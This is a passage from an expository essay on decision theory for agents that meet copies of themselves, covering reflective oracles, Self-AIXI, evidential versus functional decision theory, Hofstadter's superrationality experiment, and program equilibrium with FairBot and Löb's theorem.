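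One remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. It therefore tries things that it would otherwise think too risky. If every agent does this, the probability that a given agent's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1 in any computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that the others exist. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs. The guarantee compares an agent only with the best it can still do from its present situation, so it doesn't rule out irreversible mistakes along the way. The agents may also remain wrong about situations that never arise.

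### Converging without knowing when

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable one exists. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although it may never be possible to tell how close the latest guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can run another program, guess "runs forever", and switch to "stops" if the other program stops. The final guess is always right, but while the other program is still running, nobody knows whether the guess will change.

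The method builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it covers the first k questions, allows answer probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs involved for at most k steps. It looks for a table of answers that is consistent so far, tries to extend it at the next stage, and backtracks if that fails. It revises each entry only finitely often, but doesn't indicate which revision is the last. At stage 10, which covers ten questions, there are already more than 10³⁰ possible tables.

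A robot with a deadline would therefore have to act on a guess that might be badly wrong. The theorems show that accurate mutual prediction is consistent, but they don't provide a method a robot could use.

They also require all the players to share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and two players with different ones could each be consistent and still expect different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption seems easier to justify for copies than for strangers, because copies would at least run the same approximation of the oracle. But they would have to run it for the same length of time to be sure of getting the same guesses.

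### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning them

AIXI plans by considering each action, each observation that might follow, each action after that, and so on. With two actions and two observations per step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing more than a million possible histories. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which plans only its next action. It keeps a second list, of strategies that it might itself be following, and updates their probabilities by watching what it does. It then picks the action with the highest

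expected reward from taking the action now and afterwards behaving as it predicts it will.

The agent avoids Dennett's regress because it relies on a learned summary of its behaviour rather than simulating the decision it is making. The method can also improve itself. Each choice is slightly better than the self-model would have predicted, so the self-model learns to predict better choices, which makes the agent's estimates of the future more accurate.

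It can also get stuck with a wrong self-model. Suppose going left pays 5, while going right leads to a second fork where the agent can take 0 or 10. If the agent thinks there is only a 30% chance that it would take the 10, it values going right at 3 and goes left. It would in fact compare 10 with 0 at the second fork and take the 10, but it never gets there, so it never corrects its self-model. The agent that left the $10 bill on the table got stuck in the same way, but because of a proof.

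Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality made unjustified assumptions. They have the agent act randomly a small fraction of the time and prove that its expected reward eventually gets and stays close to the best possible. How close depends on how often it acts randomly. They also describe AIQI, an agent with no world model in the usual sense. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action directly from its record, and picks the action with the highest prediction. If several AIQI agents play together and meet certain conditions, they approach a Nash equilibrium.

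Both agents need a grain of truth about themselves. For Self-AIXI, this means that its list of possible strategies must include the strategy it actually follows, but that strategy depends on the list. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable list existed, and Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct one.

### One set of beliefs about self and world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from observing its own actions. This is a drawback for an agent that may meet its copies. Meulemans and colleagues replace the two sets of beliefs with a single set of hypotheses, which they call universes. Each universe covers the whole sequence of the agent's actions and perceptions, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent updates its beliefs after each of its own actions as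 well as after each observation.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot opposite is an exact copy, and a 30% chance that it is another model that waits half the time. Suppose also that the robot's own action doesn't tell it which of these is true. If it waits, the probability that the other robot waits is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85,

but if it goes, the probability is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With separate beliefs, it would have to use the same figure in both cases.

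The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise, like Emmy, it would have to divide by zero to work out what an action implies. If its list also contains a grain of truth about the actual universe, its predictions about itself and about the other agents almost certainly converge to the correct ones.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. In such an equilibrium, two copies can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which no Nash equilibrium allows. The result depends on an agent treating its own choice as evidence about its copy's, which evidential decision theory allows and causal decision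 theory does not.

The prior also favours similarity, because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two agents that run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description specifies the program only once. The agent therefore expects some resemblance between itself and its surroundings before it has observed anything. Meulemans and colleagues obtain the grain of truth by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor.

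The equilibrium is "subjective" because it depends on the agents' beliefs about their similarity, which may be false. Two unrelated agents might both cooperate for years because each believes that the other would mirror a defection. They would perfectly predict what actually happens, and since neither defects, neither would discover that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to an objective equilibrium, based on the agents' real similarities, only under further conditions. Convergence also takes time, so we can infer little from it about two copies that meet once at a doorway with only their priors.

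### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

Reflective oracles keep a prediction consistent by making it a probability. Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy took another approach in 2014 with perfect prediction equilibrium. They assume that players foresee the actual outcome with certainty, and they rule out any outcome that a player would have prevented if they had foreseen it.

Suppose Ann can lend Bob her tools. If she doesn't, each scores 1. If she lends them, Bob can return them with a share of his earnings, so that each scores 2, or keep them, so that he scores 3 and she scores 0. The usual analysis starts from the last move. Bob would score more by keeping the tools, so Ann doesn't lend them and each scores 1.

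Perfect prediction gives a different answer:

1. Suppose the outcome is that Ann lends the tools and Bob keeps them. Ann would have foreseen this and refused, since 1 is more than 0. This outcome therefore can't happen.
2. If Ann lends the tools, the only remaining possibility is that Bob returns them.
3. Ann prefers 2 to 1, so she lends them, and Bob returns them.

Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives this kind of test in every finite game in which the players take turns, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome would be better for every player. But the method doesn't cover games with simultaneous moves, such as matching pennies or the doorway, where it may be impossible to predict with certainty.

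The weak point is step 1. Once Bob has the tools, keeping them can't change Ann's earlier decision and would earn him an extra point. The reply is that Ann predicts perfectly, so a Bob who was going to keep the tools would never have received them. Suppose instead that she predicts correctly with probability r, and lends only if she expects the tools back. A Bob who returns tools scores 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r on average, and a Bob who keeps them scores r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. Before Ann decides, it is therefore better to be the Bob who returns them if r is more than two thirds.

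## How should a planner choose when the other player is its copy?

Bob does well to return the tools because Ann is good at predicting him. A planner facing its exact copy can easily prove that the two will do the same thing, so it doesn't have to be good at predicting. It still has to decide what they should both do. In some situations, such as the doorway, it would also help the planner to know which of the two robots it is.

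### Which robot am I?

Suppose the designers give both doorway robots the same complete description of the scene, with one robot north of the doorway and the other south of it, and a rule that the northern robot goes first. The rule would end the deadlock if each robot knew whether it was the northern one, but neither can work that out from a description they share.

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives an everyday example of what is missing. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not have had this effect unless he also believed that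 he was John Perry. Similarly, two lost campers can agree about every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of them he is. Since they already know every truth about the world, Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge, in which one ascribes a property to oneself.

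Lewis also discusses Perry's example of a man with amnesia who is lost in a library and reads his own biography without recognising himself. The man can work out who he is if he learns that exactly one person is seeing what he now sees, and who that person is. The doorway robots can't do this, because two robots see the same thing. A compass would help by giving them different inputs.

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) ask why a designer would give a robot thoughts about "I". A chess program hardly needs them, because it has only one board to think about. A robot that pursues its own goals in unpredictable surroundings has to work out what it can do, so it has to pick itself out. Its designers could build in a description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", but if the robot found that nothing fitted the description, it would lose all the beliefs that depended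 on it. If the robot has a copy, a description of its design fits both of them. Ismael and Pollock propose a symbol that works like the red dot on a map, which marks a place by its position on the map.

Ismael and Pollock then argue that the symbol "I" need not refer to anything. The designers have built a body and a program that uses the symbol in certain ways, and the robot works without any further object for "I" to name. The robot would falsely believe "I exist", and Ismael and Pollock suspect that people do too. They call this view nolipsism.

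Ismael and Pollock challenge the obvious view that "I" stands for the robot's body by describing a creature whose eyes are on long stalks. It might take itself to be at the point it sees from, three feet in front of its head, where there is nothing physical. It seems simpler to say that the creature is wrong about where it is, but they object that it could not give up that belief without also giving up beliefs such as "there is an apple in front of me". A planner doesn't have to settle whether "I" stands for its body, because the symbol is equally useful either way.

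Some philosophers doubt that such thoughts are as special as Perry supposed. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that the relations an agent must take into account to act are not, in general, the relations of words like "I" and "here" to the things they refer to. Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some of these words are essential in the sense he meant. Whichever view is right, a robot's model of itself must be connected to its motors in a way that its model of the copy is not.

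### When copies drift apart

In Dennett's comic story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons remove Dennett's brain and keep it in a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio. Technicians also build a computer duplicate of the brain. Both receive the same signals from the body, and their outputs are identical in tests lasting weeks. A switch determines which one controls the body. Its positions are unmarked, so Dennett never knows whether he is using the brain or the computer, and it makes no difference.

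At the end Dennett flips the switch in front of an audience, and a different Dennett starts to speak, desperately relieved. For two weeks this second Dennett has felt everything that happened to the body without being able to control it. Once the brain and the computer had drifted slightly out of step, each new input affected them differently, so the difference grew quickly.

Two agents with the same program and the same inputs can therefore act differently if their internal states differ. This would help at the doorway, but it is a danger when copies do well only by acting alike.

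### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which copies can do well by acting alike. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950, according to Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Suppose a planner plays one round against its copy, in separate rooms, and scores as follows:

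| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Planner defects** | 5 | 1 |

The game is the same from the copy's side, so the planner doesn't need to know which of the two it is.

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about. The planner's move has no effect on what happens in the other room, so a causal reasoner treats the copy's move as fixed. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. The expected scores are

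cooperate: 3q
defect: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each scores 1.

Evidential decision theory treats the planner's own action as evidence about everything else, including the copy's move. Let m be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the planner, whichever choice that is. Then the expected scores are

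cooperate: 3m + 0(1 − m) = 3m
defect: 1m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m.

Cooperating is better if 3m > 5 − 4m, which means m must be more than 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy, m is 1, so the planner cooperates because cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

### Lewis's case for defecting

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) defends defection by comparing the game with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a second, closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

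One way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does. Lewis points out that another prisoner in your situation is a replica of this kind, though perhaps a poor one. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Suppose the two choose alike with probability m. The expected amounts in dollars are

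leave the thousand: 1,000,000m
take it: 1,000,000(1 − m) + 1,000.

An evidential reasoner leaves the thousand if m is more than 0.5005, so a replica only slightly more accurate than chance is enough. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did. His choice would not affect whether he got the million, so taking the thousand would leave him $1,000 better off. The argument is strongest if the copy has already chosen. A friend who had seen the copy's answer would want you to defect whichever answer she saw, and it seems odd to reject advice that you know a better-informed friend would give.

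People who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem nevertheless tend to end up richer. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrational people, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. They would also say that a player who cooperated with its copy and scored 3 would have scored 5 by defecting. But no player ever scores 5 against an exact copy, because the copy makes the same move. Much of the disagreement is over whether to hold the copy's move fixed when working out what the player would have scored.

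Philosophers also dispute whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel, 1991) holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the choosers know. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis against a similar challenge from José Luis Bermúdez. Lewis's comparison seems safest for exact copies, because they really are replicas in the same predicament.

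### The evidential case for cooperating

Leslie (1991) considers a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of you in the other half. If you want a bird killed over there, you need only throw a stone in the right way here, because your double will do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He accepts that it isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for making sure things get done. He also thinks Lewis failed to accept what his own points implied.

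Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game in which a causal reasoner can't use dominance to choose. Two perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings each choose option 1 or option 2. Each scores 0 points if both choose option 1, 1 point if both choose option 2, and 2 points if they choose differently. They are certain they will choose alike, so only the first two results are possible, and option 2 looks clearly better.

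A causal reasoner has trouble reaching that answer. If it expects its duplicate to choose option 2, then option 1 is worth 2 and option 2 only 1, so it leans towards option 1. But then it should expect its duplicate to do the same, which makes option 2 better. The options look equally good only if the duplicate has a one-third probability of choosing option 1. This is like the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, and it seems a worse problem for causal decision theory than the prisoner's dilemma, where the theory at least gives a clear answer.

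Evidential decision theory has trouble with a case in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and usually gives them fatal cancer. Smoking is therefore a sign of cancer, so an evidential reasoner gives it up, although this does nothing to prevent the disease. Some versions of the theory avoid this mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the same reasoning, they would probably defect against a copy.

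### Hofstadter's twenty letters

Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, thought that rational players should cooperate even if they aren't copies. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints the magazine column from June 1983 in which he made the argument:

1. If reasoning alone determines the right move, it leads every rational player to the same move, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39.
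2. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect.
3. Each of them does better if all cooperate.
4. So a rational player cooperates.

Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do the same. He denied that one player's choice magically influences the others' choices. If you find a mistake in your division and change your answer from 49 to 39, the answers in other people's envelopes don't change, but you now expect those envelopes to contain 39.

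The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Lewis could agree that all rational players do the same thing and add that they all defect. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't help Hofstadter, because nobody works out 507 ÷ 13 by asking which answer it would be best for everyone to get.

Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to twenty friends, and *Scientific American* provided the prize money. Each friend had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and the choice counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, as in the table above. Each friend would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

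Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector received 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator received 5 × $3 = $15. Dennett was one of the cooperators. He told Hofstadter that he "would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge" than the one who sold it. He would also "feel better spending $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting". (The actual payoff for defecting against a cooperator was $5.)

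Hofstadter was pleased that Dennett cooperated but thought he did it for the wrong reason, since Dennett was saying what sort of person he wanted to be. Another friend cooperated because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third because of a coin toss. Sidney Nagel, who defected, said that he had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but that his choice wasn't going to affect anyone else's.

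Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time and, using himself as a model of the others, accurately predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated his best reply to that many cooperators and defected. He had treated his inclinations, but not his final choice, as evidence about the others.

The experiment is weak evidence of how superrational players would choose, because hardly any of the twenty players reasoned that way. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed in his letter that all the players were rational and that all of them had been told so.

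He also considered a game in which identical choices are bad for everyone. Twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one of them does. Superrational players should each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

At the doorway the same method helps very little. If both robots go with probability p, using independent random numbers, each has an average score of

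10p(1 − p) + 8p(1 − p) − 100p² = 18p − 118p².

The best value of p is 9/118, or about 7.6%, and the average score is then 0.69, hardly better than with a reflective oracle.

### Choosing for the shared program

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to cooperate with copies without making evidential decision theory's mistake in the smoking lesion problem. A planner using this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of the function that its decision process computes. For each possible output, it changes everything in its world model that depends on that function and keeps everything else the same. It picks the output with the best result.

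They compare this to two calculators. If one correctly shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies run the same function, so the planner scores 1 if the function returns "defect" and 3 if it returns "cooperate". The planner therefore cooperates. The lesion, by contrast, doesn't compute the smoker's decision, so the planner treats its chance of cancer as fixed and smokes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that evidential decision theory gives weight to spurious correlations, while causal decision theory dismisses some that matter.

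*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) expresses the functional rule in the notation of causal models. A causal reasoner compares its actions by

E[U | do(action)],

which is the expected payoff if one sets the action from outside and leaves its causes alone. A functional reasoner compares them by

E[U | do(decision rule)].

In a model of physical causes, setting the planner's rule doesn't affect its copy's rule, so the planner would defect. It would cooperate only if the model treated the copy's rule as a logical consequence of the planner's, which needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

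A good argument for the functional view starts with an engineer who writes the program before anyone copies it. Her choice causes both moves, so even by causal reasoning she should write "cooperate". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that in Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner would commit in advance to leaving the thousand dollars, whereas a functional reasoner would leave the money without a prior commitment. Lewis's supporters can agree that a cooperating program is the best one to install. But they would say that the planner itself is choosing an action, not a program, and can't affect what the copy does.

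### What if the program gave another output?

A planner that uses functional decision theory has to consider impossible situations. If its program cooperates on a certain input, that is a mathematical fact, like 507 ÷ 13 = 39. The supposition that the program defects on the same input is therefore mathematically false.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes an objection from Wolfgang Schwarz, who also proposed the puzzle about duplicates. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If the planner reasoned this way, it could conclude that defecting would make its copy cooperate, or explode. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 had much the same problem when it reasoned from a false supposition.

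Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unsettled claims, some of which must be impossible, and that a planner needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how its copy's move would change. This reply is reasonable while the planner is undecided and doesn't know which output is the impossible one, but it is less convincing if the planner has already proved what it will do.

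The planner might avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if it ran a different program, but its copy would still be running the old one. To get the right answer, the planner would have to imagine both programs changing, which again requires knowing what would happen if a program behaved differently from the way it does.

### How similar is similar enough?

Exact copies soon diverge once they see different things. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner can still cooperate if the probability that the other player makes the same choice is above 5/7. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats partial similarity in a comparable way. If two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, a planner expects the other to match its choice with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. Against an agent that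 doesn't share its decision function at all, the planner defects.

A planner may be more confident about what the other player is than about how often they would agree. Suppose it thinks that the other robot is an exact copy with probability s, and otherwise an unrelated robot that cooperates half the time. The expected scores are

cooperate: 3s + 1.5(1 − s) = 1.5 + 1.5s
defect: 1s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s.

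Cooperating is better if s is more than 3/7, or about 43%. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 5/7. An unrelated robot would match the planner's choice half the time, so when s is 3/7, the total chance of a match is 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7.

The same reasoning applies to Hofstadter's letter. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that your choice determines only the choices of players who reason as you do, so you should estimate how many there are. If seven of the other nineteen players reason like you and the remaining twelve defect, you get 7 × $3 = $21 by cooperating and 7 × $1 + 12 × $1 = $19 by defecting. With only six like you, you would get $18 by cooperating and $19 by defecting. If the players unlike you are sure to cooperate, you need at least ten like you for cooperating to earn you more, because there are more cooperators to exploit. The post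 concludes that defecting was the right choice in 1983, since almost none of Hofstadter's friends reasoned this way.

Functional decision theory requires the other player's choice to depend on the same function, not just to agree often, and it can be hard to determine whether it does. Suppose an engineer adds one line to the copy's program that makes it defect on Tuesdays. On Wednesday the two programs still give the same answer, but it isn't obvious whether they count as the same function. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that there may be no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process is running, and that the theory's advice can change abruptly with small changes in the situation. An abrupt change is harmless at a threshold such as 5/7, where both actions are worth about 2.1. It is harder to accept if the advice depends on whether the other robot counts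 as running the same function, because the theory could then recommend opposite choices against two robots that agree with the planner equally often.

Doubts about how similar the players are can also grow. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. You might worry that one person will waver. Then you notice that you are wavering yourself, infer that the others probably are too, and start to think you had better push. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt.

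A small doubt about the others shouldn't be enough to justify pushing. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of pushing, holding back is worth about $826 on average, and it remains better until that chance exceeds about 11%. The danger is in treating each new doubt of your own as a sign that everyone else has it too. Exact copies can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, since if one holds back, they all do.

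A copy that is no longer exact may still choose as the planner does, but how similar it needs to be depends on the decision. Lewis counts a replica as good if it matches him in the respects relevant to his choice, even if it differs in others. Dennett's brain and its computer duplicate soon disagreed about how to scratch an itch, but they would probably have agreed about 507 ÷ 13 for much longer. A copy that has drifted slightly will probably make the same choice as the planner when the planner finds the decision easy, but a small difference in state could change the copy's choice when the planner finds the options almost equally good.

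## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

A planner that faces an exact copy of itself can be sure that the two will act alike. Programs written by different people lack that guarantee, but they may be able to read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the others' programs and then picks an action for its player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player would score more by submitting a different program while the others' programs stayed the same.

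Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. Both players submit this program:

```
def act(other):
    if text(other) == own_text():
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player scores 3. If a player submitted anything else, the other program would defect and that player would score at most 1. The program uses text both as instructions to follow and as an object to examine, as von Neumann's machine did with its blueprint.

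Even a causal reasoner can accept this argument, because each player chooses a program before the other program reads it. The program itself just follows a fixed rule and doesn't calculate expected payoffs, as Daniel Filan remarks in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026).

Tennenholtz proves that any combination of strategies can be a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the best score they can get when the other players do all they can to hold it down. In the equilibrium, each program plays its part if all the texts match, and otherwise punishes the player whose text is different. This would get the robots through the doorway, with the northern one going first, but only because Tennenholtz also gives each program an index that identifies its player, and the doorway robots had nothing like that.

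### One changed character

If one player adds a space to the program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. In Filan's interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other.

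Looser checks are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated if the other program's text contained a string that would, on its own, mean cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament whose winner, he thinks, contained the words other programs searched for but defected anyway.

A better program would respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. But if two programs each run the other to find out what it does, they simulate each other endlessly. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, instead looked for fixed points, which are sets of actions where each program's action is its response to the others' actions. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that there may be several fixed points or none. For example, if two programs each copy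 the other's action, both cooperating and both defecting are fixed points.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it looks as if each will wait for the other to go first, find no proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 graduate students and faculty also predicted defection, after five minutes' discussion in small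 groups.

The two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and so is B.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
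4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Neither program has to wait for the other to finish, because each can prove what the other does without running it. Löb's theorem led the agent with two bills to take the $5, but here it helps both players.

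FairBot also can't be exploited if its formal system proves only truths, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. A program that defected after finding such a proof would have a different text from FairBot's, and a FairBot playing against it would find no proof that it cooperates.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use formal systems that differ in certain ways. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could safely have scored 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

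This second proof needs a stronger system. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, one must show that no proof exists that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove that the defector cooperates, because it proves everything. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that the first system is consistent, which that system can't prove itself. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against programs that always cooperate. Critch and colleagues point out that defecting against such programs could help a whole population, since defectors survive by exploiting them.

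### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot described so far could never run on a computer, because it would search forever if there were no proof. Critch's version gives up after checking every proof of up to k characters. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover this version, because it shows only that a proof exists, and that proof might be longer than k characters.

Critch proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙ for "provable in at most n characters". Suppose the system proves, for every k, that

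□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the limit f(k) grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. In proof systems designed for easy checking, it is enough for f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k.

The proof's length depends on the number of digits in k because a single general argument covers every k above the threshold. Proving a particular case only requires filling in the number, and making k a thousand times larger adds just three decimal digits. The limit therefore soon exceeds the length of the proof. If p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) = k, it follows that they cooperate once k is large enough. They defect if k is too small for any proof.

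Critch extends this to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a suitable proof. Their limits on proof length can differ, as long as both are large enough and allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer.

The search still takes a lot of computation. If proofs use 50 different symbols, the number of possible strings of 1,000 characters has about 1,700 digits, so checking them in alphabetical order is hopeless. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. That makes the method practical for players who can agree on where to look, but such players could often have agreed on a text to match instead. In 2022 Critch and colleagues expected that somebody could get two FairBots to cooperate on an ordinary computer using existing proof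 software, but listed this as an open problem.

### A trusting program that defects

Critch and colleagues also consider a program that seems friendlier than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It never exploits another program, since it defects only after finding such a proof. Yet with a large enough limit on proof length, two copies of it defect against each other. If there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof. With a limit of ten characters, they would find no proof and cooperate.

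The same pattern appears in programs that try to prove something about the effect of their own cooperation:

| Rule | Two copies, with a large limit |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only if you prove that the other cooperates | both cooperate |
| Defect only if you prove that the other defects | both defect |
| Cooperate only if you prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" | both cooperate |
| Defect only if you prove "if I cooperate, the other defects" | both defect |

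In each case the copies do whatever they were looking for a proof of, so the outcome depends on which action is the default, but in the opposite way from what most people expect.

The table doesn't settle what happens when programs with different rules meet. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when FairBot meets the trusting program in the second row, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, but they could not prove it. This is difficult to prove because one program's search may run out while the other has no way to prove that it will.

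They suggest that organisations about to open their inner workings to each other should first switch from cooperating until they see signs of betrayal to cooperating only when they have evidence that the other side will cooperate. This advice is reasonable in general, but the theorems support it only for organisations whose rules respond to evidence as exactly as these programs respond to proofs.

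### Running the other program

Simulation can work too if it has a random way to stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that occasionally cooperates outright, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. If it cooperates outright with probability 0.05, it looks like this:

```
def act(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
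    return run(other, own_text())
```

When two such programs meet, each simulation probably starts another. Eventually one program cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies the result of the one it was simulating, so both players cooperate. The chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 programs on average, counting the outermost one, and more than 100 in only about 0.6% of cases.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating, except that here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

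Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against a program that always defects, it scores 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, an average of 0.95. That is 0.05 less than it would score by always defecting. The defector averages

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

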